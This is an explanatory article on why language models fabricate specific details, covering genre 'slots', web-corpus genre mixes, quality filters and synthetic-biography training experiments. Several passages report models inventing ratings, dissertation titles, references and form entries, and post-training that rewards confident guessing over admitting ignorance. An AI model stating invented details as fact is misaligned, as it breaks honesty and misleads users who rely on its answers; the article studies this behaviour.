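# Genre Conventions in Web Training Data and the Details Language Models Make Up

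## What are fabricated details, and how could a genre cause them?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, often make up specific details, such as star ratings, dates, statistics and professional credentials. Researchers class these as "hallucination", the general term for false or unsupported model output. One explanation is that web pages in a given genre tend to contain certain kinds of detail, and a model trained on those pages can learn to supply such details whether or not it has information to support them.

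Suppose someone gives a model the top of a review page for a restaurant that doesn't exist, with the name "Lantern & Rye", a street address and the heading "Reviews". The model continues with 4.5 stars, a count of 312 reviews and a line about a neighborhood favorite that opened in 2009. Nobody asked for these details, but a reader who knows review pages would expect them. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a test of hallucination, gives a similar example in which a user asks about Storyhouse, a nonexistent Hong Kong bookstore, and the model praises its unique collections.

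*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that newer models still fabricate references. It also cites an earlier audit that found a surgery paper in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

### What counts as a fabricated detail

A fabricated detail is a specific name, number, date, rating, quotation or credential that a model states without basis and that is false or refers to nothing. For example, the 4.5-star rating for Lantern & Rye refers to nothing because the restaurant does not exist. *HAD* (2025), a classification of hallucinations, separates invented entities from invented information about real ones, and fabricated details include both. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) ties plausibility to a kind of text in its category "detail invention", which covers details that do not exist but would look plausible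 in a real context or an encyclopedia-style passage.

A correct guess is a borderline case of fabrication. A model with no information about a real restaurant may give it 4.5 stars and happen to be right. The model produces this rating the same way it produces a wrong one, but a count of falsehoods won't include it.

Copied falsehoods are also hard to classify. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, give the older definition of hallucination, which they call the standard one, as content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to a source. This suits summarization, where there is a source to compare with. Bang and colleagues extend the definition to text that a model writes from memory, counting output as hallucination if it is inconsistent with the training data or the input. On their definition, a model that repeats an error from its training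 data has a factuality problem but has not hallucinated. Similarly, a copied falsehood is not strictly a fabricated detail, because it has a basis, though a bad one. But nobody can tell from the output alone whether a false detail was copied or fabricated, so copying remains a possible explanation.

### How a model comes to write a rating

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the name DEEPSEEK, split into D, EEP, SEE and K. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

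Pretraining, the first training stage, adjusts the model until its probabilities fit a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues documents. It writes "unknown" about as often as the word appears in documents like the one it is continuing, and review pages seldom give "unknown" as the star rating.

Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Kuzman, Mozetič and Ljubešić (2023) describe in *ChatGPT* how OpenAI did this for the system of that name. OpenAI first trained the model further on prompts with answers written by people. People then compared several of the model's answers, and OpenAI used their choices to train a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make the assistant more likely to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

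None of these steps requires the model to check that Lantern & Rye exists before it writes a "4". The model may still contain a relevant signal, since Kalai and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model's internal activity helps predict whether its statements are accurate. Training uses that signal only as far as it improves prediction or earns reward.

### Genres, registers and slots

A genre is a kind of text that people recognize by its purpose and form, such as a user review or a press release. Genre is separate from topic, and Kuzman and colleagues note that keywords alone do not identify a text's genre. A page about Lantern & Rye could be a review, a news story about its closure or a health inspector's report. The predictions below depend on the fact that either genre or topic can vary while the other stays fixed.

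Linguists also use the term "register" for a variety of text tied to a situation of use. Biber and Conrad's textbook *Register, Genre, and Style* treats register and genre as two ways of looking at the same texts. Register features run throughout a text and serve its situation. Conversation, for instance, is full of "I" and "you" because people are talking to each other. Genre features are more a matter of convention and may occur only once, often at the beginning or end of a text, like the greeting of a letter.

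Like that greeting, a birth date in a biography appears once, roughly where readers expect it. A slot is a place where the genre calls for a certain kind of detail. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), a study that trains models on synthetic biographies, gives every invented person the same six attributes, which are close to a list of the genre's slots: birth place, birth date, university, major, company and current location.

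In *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) argue that language models must pick up genres, since any language model is a model of the varieties of language in its training corpus. Their argument is theoretical and concerns language use in general, and it doesn't address slots. In a small practical test in early 2023, Kuzman and colleagues asked ChatGPT to sort 100 English web texts into nine genres, and it got 72% right without training for the task.

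### The genre explanation is two claims

People tend to state the genre explanation as one idea, but it has two parts, and they could fail separately. The probability that a model writes a particular detail splits into two factors:

P(kind, value | genre, subject) = P(kind | genre, subject) × P(value | kind, genre, subject)

This is only the chain rule of probability and is true of any model. The explanation adds an assumption about each factor.

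The **slot claim** is that genre largely determines which kinds of detail appear. In symbols, P(kind | genre, subject) is close to P(kind | genre). For example, a restaurant review includes a star rating whether the restaurant is famous, obscure or imaginary.

The **value claim** is that when the model lacks a fact, it fills the slot with a value from the genre prior. This prior is the distribution of values the model predicts for that slot when it has no information about the particular subject. If most ratings in the training pages are between 4 and 5 stars, most invented ratings will be too.

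The slot claim could be true even if the value claim is false. A model might always give an opening year but base it on cues in the prompt, such as 1780 for "Ye Olde Lantern" and 2019 for "Lantern Lab". The reverse is also possible. If a user asks for the opening year, the model includes one because of the question rather than the genre, but the year it gives may still come from the genre prior.

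An example from before chatbots fits the slot claim. Ji and colleagues describe systems that turn tables of data into prose, and give a basketball report as one example. The table has each team's wins, losses, points and a few other figures for the game. Game reports often mention streaks, and this one adds that Houston has won "six of their last seven", which is not in the table. Ji and colleagues trace such errors partly to training examples whose human-written text contains facts missing from the paired table, so the system learns to add unsupported facts.

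Kalai and colleagues found something similar when they asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title and added an unrequested university and year. The years were 2002, 2005 and 2007, but the correct year is 2001. Mentions of a dissertation usually include a university and a year, so the slot claim would explain why the chatbots added them. A habit, acquired in post-training, of giving fuller answers than the user asked for would also explain it.

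### Four rival explanations

Models may fabricate a detail simply because the fact is rare in the corpus. Kalai and colleagues observe that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, while other people's birthdays may occur only once, in an obituary. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) provides the best evidence that models respond to invented subjects much as they do to rare real ones. It tests models on 62,411 non-existent terms and entities, made by recombining pieces of real ones (a conference named "Methods in Intelligent Human", for example), and records how often they decline to answer. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the rates for non-existent concepts correlated at 0.777 with those for rare real concepts, but at only 0.306 with those for common ones. A model probably handles Lantern & Rye much like a real restaurant with hardly any web presence.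 Rarity predicts when a model will go wrong, but explains little about why it adds a review count unprompted.

**Copying.** A model may copy a falsehood from a page in its training corpus. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) searched training corpora for the sources of false statements by older models. Copying explained a good share of the non-existent software packages, but far fewer of the meetings between historical figures whose lives never overlapped. The two figures' names rarely occurred in the same document, so there was probably no page to copy from. There was probably no page to copy Lantern & Rye from either, unless another restaurant has that name.

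Post-training may teach models to guess rather than admit they don't know. Nine of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined score answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Under such grading, even guessing a birthday at random, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Post-training can't be the only cause, since Kalai and colleagues also prove that pretraining alone produces some guessing, but it could explain why assistants guess so readily.

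A request for reviews of Lantern & Rye presupposes that the restaurant exists, and the model may accept this. In Jung and Gonen's tests, six widely used open models treated a non-existent concept as real in 16.2% of cases when asked whether it existed, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. Presupposition doesn't always raise the rate. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, accepted 14.3% of invented terms when asked if they existed, but supplied a date for only 0.9% of them. Presupposition also doesn't explain the differences among questions that all presuppose the concept. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash explained the meaning of 41.6% of the invented terms but dated only 14.1%. Jung and Gonen suggest that models fabricate more where a wider range of answers would sound plausible. If so, the kind of detail matters even when the presupposition is the same. That is consistent with the genre explanation,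 but it isn't evidence about genres.

The explanations come apart when one thing changes and the other stays fixed.

| Explanation | Genre changes, subject stays | Subject changes, genre stays |
|---|---|---|
| Genre | The kinds of detail change; where the fact is missing, values follow the new genre's prior | The kinds of detail stay; values for unknown subjects follow one common distribution |
| Rarity | The error rate for any given fact stays the same | Errors increase as the subject gets rarer |
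| Copying | The same false value tends to return | Falsehoods change with the pages about each subject; a subject with no pages has none |
| Rewarded guessing | Guessing is most common where the task resembles one that training rewarded, and the pattern is weaker in the base model | Guessing occurs wherever the model is unsure |
| Presupposition | Nothing changes if both requests take the subject for granted | Fabrication occurs for any non-existent subject that the request treats as real |

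These predictions describe each explanation acting alone, but there is no reason to expect only one to be at work. Ravichander and colleagues found no single cause behind the errors they traced. When models gave US senators the wrong universities, the right ones were often in the corpus, so neither copying nor a missing fact explains those errors. The value claim itself depends on rarity, because it applies only when the model lacks the fact. A false opening year for a real but obscure restaurant might require a year that the corpus hardly mentions, a page layout with a place for it, and training that discouraged the answer "unknown".

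Some experiments can still rule out possible causes. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave models a social media post with 12,400 likes and no visible replies, asked how people were reacting, and changed only the format of the answer. In free prose, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of trials. When it had to fill in a form with a required field for sentiment, it invented one in all 40 trials. An empty field can explain this increase, but rarity, copying and presupposition cannot, because the missing facts, the training corpus and the question were identical in both conditions.

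Post-training can also cause models to fabricate details. Usman prefers this explanation, arguing that developers train models hard to complete forms and only gently to abstain. The differences among Anthropic's models support his view. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the same form every time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled it with invented details in 90% of trials. A data form is also not a web genre. A companion test, which used support tickets for calls without transcripts, doesn't support the claim that genre supplies the invented values. GPT-5.5 reported that the customer was "frustrated", apparently because the ticket listed high priority and three earlier contacts, which are details of the case rather than conventions of a genre.

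## Which genres make up web training text, and what details do they call for?

Most of the text that language models learn from comes from crawls, which are automated downloads of huge numbers of web pages. The largest public source is Common Crawl, a foundation that has been collecting pages for about 18 years. The genre explanation holds only if this text contains many pages of each genre, and if pages of the same genre include the same kinds of detail often enough for a model to learn the pattern. Researchers have measured how common each genre is much better than how often its pages share the same kinds of detail.

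### How linguists sort texts into registers

In *Variation across Speech and Writing* (1988), the linguist Douglas Biber analyzed registers by counting grammatical and other linguistic features. He collected texts from many situations, such as phone calls, personal letters, news reports and academic articles, and counted 67 features in each, including past-tense verbs, first-person pronouns and contractions. He expressed the counts as rates per 1,000 words to compare texts of different lengths. He then used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find which features rise and fall together. One group of features separates conversation, which has more pronouns, contractions and hedges like "sort of", from informational prose, which has more nouns and longer words.

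This method isn't designed to find slots, because a birth date that appears once in a long biography barely changes any rate. Biber's list includes hedges but has no separate count for numbers, dates or proper names.

Applying register analysis to the web required a set of categories that covered the web. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, recount that early researchers started from lists of registers they expected to find online, and missed much of what was there. Egbert, Biber and Davies (2015) instead built a corpus meant to represent the whole English-language web, and relied on ordinary users to classify the pages. This became the Corpus of Online Registers of English, or CORE. The version of its scheme now in use has nine main registers, divided into 25 subregisters:

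- Narrative, such as news and blogs
- Opinion, such as reviews, opinion blogs and sermons
- Informational Description, such as wikis
- Informational Persuasion, such as advertisements and commercial sites
- How-to-Instructions
- Interactive Discussion, such as forums
- Spoken, such as interviews
- Lyrical, such as songs and poems
- Machine Translation, for pages that software has translated

People can't label billions of pages by hand, so researchers use hand-labeled pages to train a classifier, a program that predicts the labels of other pages. HPLT, a European project that publishes web text in 193 languages, includes these predictions in its data. Its classifier scores each page for every register. Myntti and colleagues assigned a page to each register that scored above 0.4, so a page can have several registers or none. By their count, the English part of HPLT has about 695 billion tokens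 of Informational Description, 545 billion of Narrative, 421 billion of Informational Persuasion and 416 billion of Opinion.

### The mix of genres in a crawl

CORE's main registers are too broad to show how many press releases or listicles a model is trained on. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) uses finer categories. Its system, WebOrganizer, gives every page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. A page's format, meaning its style, purpose and origin, is close to its genre.

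Wettig and colleagues had Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, label a sample of pages. They then trained a much smaller classifier on those labels and ran it on 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, after removing duplicates and obvious junk. The table shows the percentage of tokens in nine of the formats, before and after two quality filters.

| Format | Cleaned crawl | After FineWeb-Edu filter | After DCLM-fasttext filter |
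|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Product page | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| News article | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Knowledge article (such as Wikipedia) | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Organizational news, including press releases | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Listicle | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| User review | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| About page of an organization | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| About page of a person | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

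Most of the remaining text is in comment sections (8.3% of the cleaned crawl), content listings such as search results (7.9%), essays and other professional nonfiction (6.6%), and smaller formats.

User reviews make up 1.9% of the corpus, or 3.8 billion tokens. If a review page averaged 1,000 tokens, that would be 3.8 million pages, and developers today often use corpora many times larger. The 1.9% also leaves out many of the ratings in the corpus, because WebOrganizer gives each page only one format. A shop's page for a kettle with forty customer reviews, for example, probably counts as a product page.

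The smallest shares are the least certain. The small classifier agreed with Llama 91.8% of the time on pages where Llama was at least 75% confident of the format, but those were only 79% of the pages, and the rest were presumably harder. Errors in a large category can also distort a small one. If the classifier mistook 1% of personal blog text for personal about pages, that would add about 0.23 percentage points to a category that totals 1.1%.

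An earlier study, *Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye et al., 2024), classified the pages in more than 90 snapshots of Common Crawl. Homepages (of organizations, products and individuals), news articles and blogs made up over 65% of documents. This figure isn't directly comparable with WebOrganizer's percentages, because it counts documents rather than tokens and uses broader categories, but blogs, news and promotional pages are prominent in both.

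The mix also depends on how the pages were chosen. Sharoff (2020) compared three corpora used for earlier language models in *Know thy corpus!*. OpenWebText, a public imitation of the corpus behind OpenAI's GPT-2, contains pages whose links got at least three upvotes on Reddit. It had considerably more current news and political argument than Wikipedia or ukWaC, a broad crawl of British sites. Commercial promotion was one of the larger topics in ukWaC. People don't often recommend sales pages, so a corpus of recommended links has fewer of them.

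*propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) compared six European languages in FineWeb-2 and found that the mix of content types differed between them, even though the corpus uses the same processing steps for each. WebOrganizer's percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to other languages. They also can't be assumed to describe the training data of the leading commercial models, since Parmar and colleagues note that most developers of such models don't disclose how they build their corpora.

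Wettig and colleagues also measured how much a page's topic reveals about its format, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything), and got about 0.10. Some topics and formats tend to occur together, such as software development and documentation, but most formats occur across many topics. A model is therefore trained on reviews of restaurants, novels and power drills, which gives it a chance to learn what reviews have in common apart from their subjects.

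### What quality filters do to the mix

Developers usually train on only part of a web crawl, which they often select with a quality filter, a program that scores each page and keeps the best. FineWeb-Edu's filter imitates ratings of educational value by Meta's Llama 3 70B. The DCLM-fasttext filter favors pages whose wording resembles a reference set made up mostly of conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4. Both filters in effect select by genre, though that isn't their purpose.

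Product pages, organizational news, listicles, user reviews and both kinds of about page together make up 22.7% of the cleaned crawl. Their share falls to 11.3% after the FineWeb-Edu filter and 8.4% after DCLM-fasttext. The FineWeb-Edu filter cuts user reviews from 1.9% to 0.2% and raises knowledge articles from 3.6% to 15.2%. DCLM-fasttext keeps more of the reviews but removes most of the organizational news.

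If the genre explanation is right, such a filter should change which details a model tends to supply, rather than stop it from supplying them. Encyclopedia articles also call for many details, such as birth dates, populations and founding years. FineWeb-Edu's selection contains far fewer star ratings and many more birth dates. It still contains some ratings, because even 0.2% of a ten-trillion-token corpus is 20 billion tokens.

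Wettig and colleagues also tested how much of the filters' benefit comes from changing the mix of topics and formats. They trained models of about one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on text with the same topic and format shares as FineWeb-Edu's selection, but picked the pages within each category at random. These models kept 84% of the filter's average gain on nine benchmarks. The same test for DCLM-fasttext gave only 35%. Much of the FineWeb-Edu filter's benefit therefore comes from favoring certain subjects and genres.

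However, the mix explains much less of how filtering changes a model's predictions. Wettig and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, on pages from the cleaned crawl that they had kept out of training. Perplexity was 12.1 for a model trained on the unfiltered mix, 14.7 for one trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection, and 12.9 for one trained on random pages chosen to match the mix of that selection. Most of the increase therefore came from which pages the filter chose within each category. A filter could leave the share of biographies unchanged and still alter the details a model predicts in a biography, for example by keeping the scholarly ones.

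Promotional text can also survive filtering. Idahl and colleagues examined 10,000 documents from each of the five quality levels in Nemotron-CC, Nvidia's web corpus. Even the "high" level included some pages that were heavily or purely marketing.

### Different labels for the same page

The measured share of a genre in a corpus depends partly on who defined the categories, and these differ across two other large labeling projects. In *Essential-Web v1.0*, Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025) labeled 23.6 billion documents, totaling 24 trillion tokens, and gave each document a type from each of two lists. One list copies WebOrganizer's formats, and the other has 16 types of their own. Idahl and colleagues built propella-1, a family of small models that label documents on 18 properties, and released labels for over three billion documents. One of these properties is content type, which has 18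 possible values, and a document can have several of them.

| Genre | WebOrganizer | HPLT main register | Essential-Web's own list | propella-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User review | User Review | Opinion | Reviews / Criticism | Review or critique |
| Biography | About (Personal), Knowledge Article or Nonfiction Writing | Informational Description | Personal or Reference | No separate type |
| Press release | News (Org.) | No separate register | Government / Political | Press release |
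| Product page | Product Page | Informational Persuasion | E-Commerce or Promotional | Transactional |
| Listicle | Listicle | No separate register | No separate type | No separate type |

Biographies are the hardest genre to count. WebOrganizer puts a scientist's own homepage under personal about pages, her Wikipedia entry under knowledge articles, and her obituary under nonfiction writing. The 1.1% for personal about pages therefore covers only part of the biographical text in the crawl, and none of the four schemes gives a total. The missing total matters because biographies are one of the most common test cases in research on fabricated details.

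Press releases are a little easier to measure. WebOrganizer groups them with other organizational announcements, such as company blog posts, so the press releases it labeled correctly make up at most 3.4% of the corpus. Essential-Web's own list includes press releases only as an example under "Government / Political", so it is unclear where a company's product announcement belongs.

All the accuracy figures for WebOrganizer and propella-1 measure agreement with other language models, not with people. Wettig and colleagues compared their classifier with Llama, and Idahl and colleagues compared theirs with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. If these large models systematically mislabel press releases, a classifier that makes the same mistakes will still score well. Human readers labeled CORE's texts, but its main registers are broad, which makes them less useful for studying slots.

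Besides choosing pages with such labels, a developer can use them to tell the model where each training page came from, by attaching a tag to the page.

### The details each genre calls for

The table lists the usual slots in five genres, along with the wording that writers use when a detail is missing.

| Genre | Usual slots | Usual wording when a detail is missing |
|---|---|---|
| User review | Star rating, number of reviews, date of visit or purchase, reviewer's name, pros and cons | "No reviews yet" |
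| Biography | Birth date and place, education, employers, job titles, awards, notable works | "c. 1840", "date of birth unknown" |
| Press release | City and date, executive's name and title, quotation from the executive, figures for growth or funding, company description with founding year, press contact | Usually none; the writer leaves the detail out |
| Product page | Price, model number, dimensions, materials, warranty, average customer rating | "Price on request", "Out of stock" |
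| Listicle | Number of items in the title, a name for each item, a reason or statistic for each, sometimes a price or location | Usually none; the writer picks another item |

Some of these slots appear in the definitions that annotators use. Idahl and colleagues describe reviews as offering judgments and ratings, perhaps with pros and cons or a scoring system, and their definition of a press release mentions quotes from executives. Wettig and colleagues recognize listicles partly by titles like "Top 10". These definitions are evidence that people who classify web pages associate these details with these genres, but they don't show how often the details occur. The other entries in the table are based on familiar conventions rather than measured frequencies.

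The last column matters because a base model leaves a slot empty only about as often as writers do in its training pages. Biographers have a standard way to say that they couldn't find a birth date. Press releases and listicles rarely mention a missing fact, because a company knows its own founding year and a listicle writer who knows nothing about a restaurant leaves the restaurant out.

Slots also differ in how likely a guess is to be right. A rating from one to five stars in half-star steps has nine possible values, so a blind guess is sometimes right. A birth date has thousands of possible values, and an executive's quotation has no fixed list of them, so an invented quotation is almost certainly false. Filling slots by guessing could therefore produce very different numbers of detectable errors in a review and a press release.

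*Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026) rated about 13 million three-sentence passages from Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens. One scale, temporal grounding, measures from 1 to 5 how firmly a passage places the reader in time, and another does the same for place. Most web text scored above the minimum on both, which Johnson and colleagues attribute to the abundance of dates and place names online. Wikipedia scored high on temporal grounding, while Reddit posts and the books in Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly older works, scored lower.

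These results fit the idea that encyclopedia writing calls for dates. But phrases like "one winter evening" also raise the temporal grounding score, so it doesn't measure dates alone. The sample was also chosen to favor passages that tell a story, so its averages don't describe the whole corpus.

Johnson and colleagues also found wide variation within genres. They scored each document on 12 narrative features, including emotion, conflict, sensory detail, time and place. On average, the spread of scores within one WebOrganizer format was 0.89 times the spread across the whole corpus. Documentation was far more uniform, at 0.31, while creative writing varied slightly more than the corpus, at 1.01. This is so far only weak evidence against the slot claim, which says that genre largely determines the kinds of detail on a page, because most of the 12 features have little to do with slots. Two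 restaurant reviews can differ completely in emotion and both give a star rating. A better test would measure how often each slot appears in a large sample of pages from one genre, such as the percentage of biographies that give a birth date.

### Training models on one register at a time

If models learn from genres, changing the genres in the training text should change the model. Myntti and colleagues tested this by training a separate model on each of CORE's nine main registers and each of three narrower classes: news articles, descriptions of a thing or person, and pages that are both instructional and informational. For comparison, they trained another model on a random sample of all registers. All the models had 1.71 billion parameters and the same design, and each trained on up to 100 billion tokens. The text came from a version of HPLT without the final cleaning step, which might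 have removed more of some registers than others.

Myntti and colleagues then tested every model on nine standard multiple-choice benchmarks covering school science, general knowledge, and common sense about objects and social situations. Random guessing would score about 31% on average.

| Training text | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Both instructional and informational | 46.5 |
| Random sample of all registers | 45.7 |
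| Description of a thing or person | 45.2 |
| Opinion | 44.7 |
| How-to-Instructions | 44.7 |
| Narrative | 44.1 |
| Informational Description | 43.7 |
| Interactive Discussion | 43.1 |
| Spoken | 42.2 |
| News | 41.8 |
| Informational Persuasion | 39.3 |
| Machine Translation | 37.4 |
| Lyrical | 35.8 |

Differences of a point or less may be chance, since there was only one model for each kind of text, but larger gaps are less likely to be. The model trained on Informational Persuasion, the register of advertisements and commercial sites, was one of the weakest and did worse than random guessing on the harder of two science benchmarks. News did surprisingly badly, given that many people would consider it high-quality text. On average it scored below Narrative, its parent register, but it scored higher than Narrative on the harder science benchmark and on MMLU, a test of 57 academic and professional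 subjects. Myntti and colleagues suggest that news stories cover many of the topics in MMLU, such as politics and business.

Opinion also helped more than expected, especially when combined with other genres. A model trained on equal parts of How-to-Instructions, descriptions, and the instructional-informational pages scored 46.6%, the same as a model trained on the widely used FineWeb corpus. Adding an equal part of Opinion raised the score to 47.5%, the best result in the study. Adding Narrative as well lowered it to 47.2%, and then adding Interactive Discussion lowered it to 46.4%.

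Myntti and colleagues didn't test user reviews separately from the rest of Opinion, which also contains opinion blogs and sermons, so their result doesn't show that reviews themselves make models better. A result from Wettig and colleagues points the other way. They trained 512 very small models on different mixes of formats and used the results to predict the best mix for two of the same benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag (a test of choosing sensible endings for sentences). User reviews made up 0.0% of the predicted mix after rounding. The two studies use different categories and sets of benchmarks, so they don't strictly contradict each other.

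Myntti and colleagues' benchmarks did not measure fabrication. In a multiple-choice test, the model picks from given answers, so the test can't show whether it would include a founding year in its own text or make one up when it lacks the right one. The low score on science questions of the model trained on commercial pages doesn't show whether that model invents more prices and customer ratings than the others.

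The same models would be good for testing the slot claim. Researchers could give each one the same opening lines about a person and compare the kinds of detail it adds. The person should be invented, because the models were trained on different facts as well as different genres.

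## How does training teach the kind of detail before the detail itself?

The closest experiments so far use a corpus made up entirely of biographies of invented people. The researchers choose all the facts, so they know exactly what a model could have learned about each person. They can also test the model at intervals during training to see when it learns what a birth date looks like and when it learns which date belongs to which person.

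### Biographies of invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, designed a corpus of this kind because it's hard to tell where a model trained on web text got an answer. If it gives Abraham Lincoln's birthday correctly, it may have learned the date from a biography, or its corpus may have contained the same question with the answer. They made up 100,000 people, each with a unique full name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and the employer's city. A program picks the values at random, except for the employer's city, which depends on the employer. It then writes one sentence per attribute, using about 50 templates for each. In one entry, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park.

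Their main finding was that a model trained on only one version of each biography could recite the text but struggled to answer questions about the people in it, even after further training on questions and answers. It did much better when the corpus had several versions of each biography, with different wording or sentence order. Later studies therefore vary the text, so that a correct answer reflects knowledge of the fact rather than memory of a sentence.

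Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues adapted these biographies for *How do language models learn facts?* For each person, they used 20 of each attribute's 25 templates for training and the other five for testing. In the standard run, they trained a small model with 44 million parameters on about two million biographies of 64,000 people, roughly 32 per person.

### What a model can predict from the genre alone

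Zucchet and colleagues track the model's knowledge through its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the text. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, the loss for that token is −log₂ p bits. The loss is 0 bits when p is 1, 1 bit when p is 1/2, and 2 bits when p is 1/4. The loss for a date is the sum of the losses for its tokens.

Only the loss on the attribute values is counted, and it is compared with a "no knowledge" baseline, the lowest average loss a model can reach if it knows how the values are distributed across the population but nothing about any individual.

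Allen-Zhu and Li's birth dates make a simple example. They cover 200 years, with 12 months and 28 days in each month, so there are 200 × 12 × 28 = 67,200 equally likely dates. An untrained model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and a date takes three, each token costs about 15 bits and the date about 45. A model that knows only the genre puts all its probability on dates and divides it equally among them, so its loss is

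−log₂(1/67,200) ≈ 16.04 bits.

Learning the genre has removed about 29 of the 45 bits, but the model still gets only one birth date in 67,200 right. The wrong dates would look plausible to a reader who doesn't know the person.

The same arithmetic suggests why the model learns the genre's conventions first. Learning the form of birth dates lowers its loss on all two million biographies, while learning one person's birthday lowers it on about 32 of them.

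An attribute with fewer values has a lower baseline loss. Zucchet and colleagues use 100 majors, so a model with no knowledge of individuals has a loss of 6.6 bits on the major and is right 1% of the time.

### The three phases

Training went through three phases. In the first, very short phase, the loss fell to the no-knowledge baseline as the model learned the general distribution of values. In the second, the loss plateaued there, with accuracy close to zero. In the third, the loss fell below the baseline, which can happen only if the model has learned something about particular people.

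Zucchet and colleagues varied the population from 4,000 to 256,000 people and found that the plateau grew almost in proportion. One likely reason is that the model needs several biographies of the same person to learn that a date belongs to them, since any date would fit the genre in a single biography. At 128 biographies per training step, each person appears about once every 500 steps in a population of 64,000, but only once every 2,000 steps in a population of 256,000. The three phases also appeared in models of up to 400 million parameters and in one with a recurrent architecture.

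Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that a simplified model passes through a similar stage. Each training sequence contains a subject (such as France) and a relation (such as "capital") among irrelevant tokens, and the model has to predict the answer. If there are many more subjects than relations, at some point in training the model's predictions come arbitrarily close to the distribution of answers for the relation alone. At that point, the model answers a question about the capital of France with the capital of a random country. Nichani and colleagues call this a "hallucination" stage and also observed it in a small experiment with 16 subjects and four relations, each with eight possible answers. The loss first leveled off at the value expected from guessing among the eight answers for the right relation, and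 only later fell to zero.

These experiments test the value claim more directly than the slot claim. The biography templates always state the attribute before the value ("holds a degree in"), and the loss covers only the value, so the sentence already gives the kind of detail before the part the model is trained to predict.

Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) come closer to the slot claim in *Facts in Stats*. They trained tiny models on sequences of meaningless tokens in which each template reserves two positions for a pair of "fact" tokens. Given the first half of a sequence, the models had to write the second half, with the right fact token in the right position and ordinary tokens everywhere else. The models learned where a fact goes before they learned which fact goes there. Longer sequences made the positions harder to learn, which delayed learning the facts too. Slots in real biographies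 are less fixed, because writers can move them or leave them out.

### Why facts take so long

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions, using weights that set how much each position draws from each earlier token. Feed-forward layers, often called MLPs, process each position separately, and earlier research suggests that they store much of the model's factual knowledge. For the model to recall a birthday, attention has to carry information from the name to the place where the date goes.

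Zucchet and colleagues found that attention to the name was especially low during the first phase and rose throughout the plateau. During that first phase, the model was probably attending to words like "was born on" instead, because they show what kind of value comes next.

To test whether this slows learning, the researchers trained a reference model and saved copies at different stages. They then trained a new model from the same initial parameters, but replaced its attention weights with those a saved copy produced for the same text. The new model still had to learn all the facts itself. It learned better when the copy came from later in the plateau, and when the copy came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau.

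Attention from steps 500 and 1,000 was worse than attention from before any training. Learning the kind of detail therefore seems to interfere with learning the detail itself, at least for a while. Zucchet and colleagues attribute this to how training corrects errors. When the model predicts a wrong date, the correction travels back along the attention weights, so if the model barely attends to the name, little of the correction reaches it.

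### Confident guesses about strangers

Zucchet and colleagues used 16,000 people absent from the training corpus to test whether a model returns to its plateau predictions for unfamiliar names. Shortly after the plateau, as the model learned facts about the people in its corpus, its loss on the absent people rose above the no-knowledge baseline. This makes the value claim harder to defend.

A loss above the baseline means the model has become too confident in wrong answers. Suppose it gives one wrong birth date a probability of 90% and divides the remaining 10% equally among the other 67,199 dates. The correct date then has a probability of about 1 in 672,000, and the loss is 19.4 bits instead of the baseline 16.0. The model is no more accurate than before, but it now gives one date most of the probability without evidence for it.

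The wrong answers are presumably still dates, so this doesn't contradict the slot claim. It does complicate the value claim, because the model's guess about a stranger depends on the name and isn't just a draw from the genre prior. The name may matter because it resembles names the model has seen. The corpus builds its names from 900 given names and 1,000 surnames, so every stranger shares parts of a name with many people in it. An unfamiliar name might partly activate what the model has stored about those people, as "Lantern & Rye" might activate facts about restaurants with similar names. Zucchet and colleagues leave open which people influence the guess.

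The genre prior could still show up in answers about many unfamiliar people. If the model confidently gives a different date for each unfamiliar name, the invented dates together may be distributed much like the real ones. A researcher would have to ask about the same person repeatedly to tell whether the model is drawing each answer from the prior, since its answer would then keep changing.

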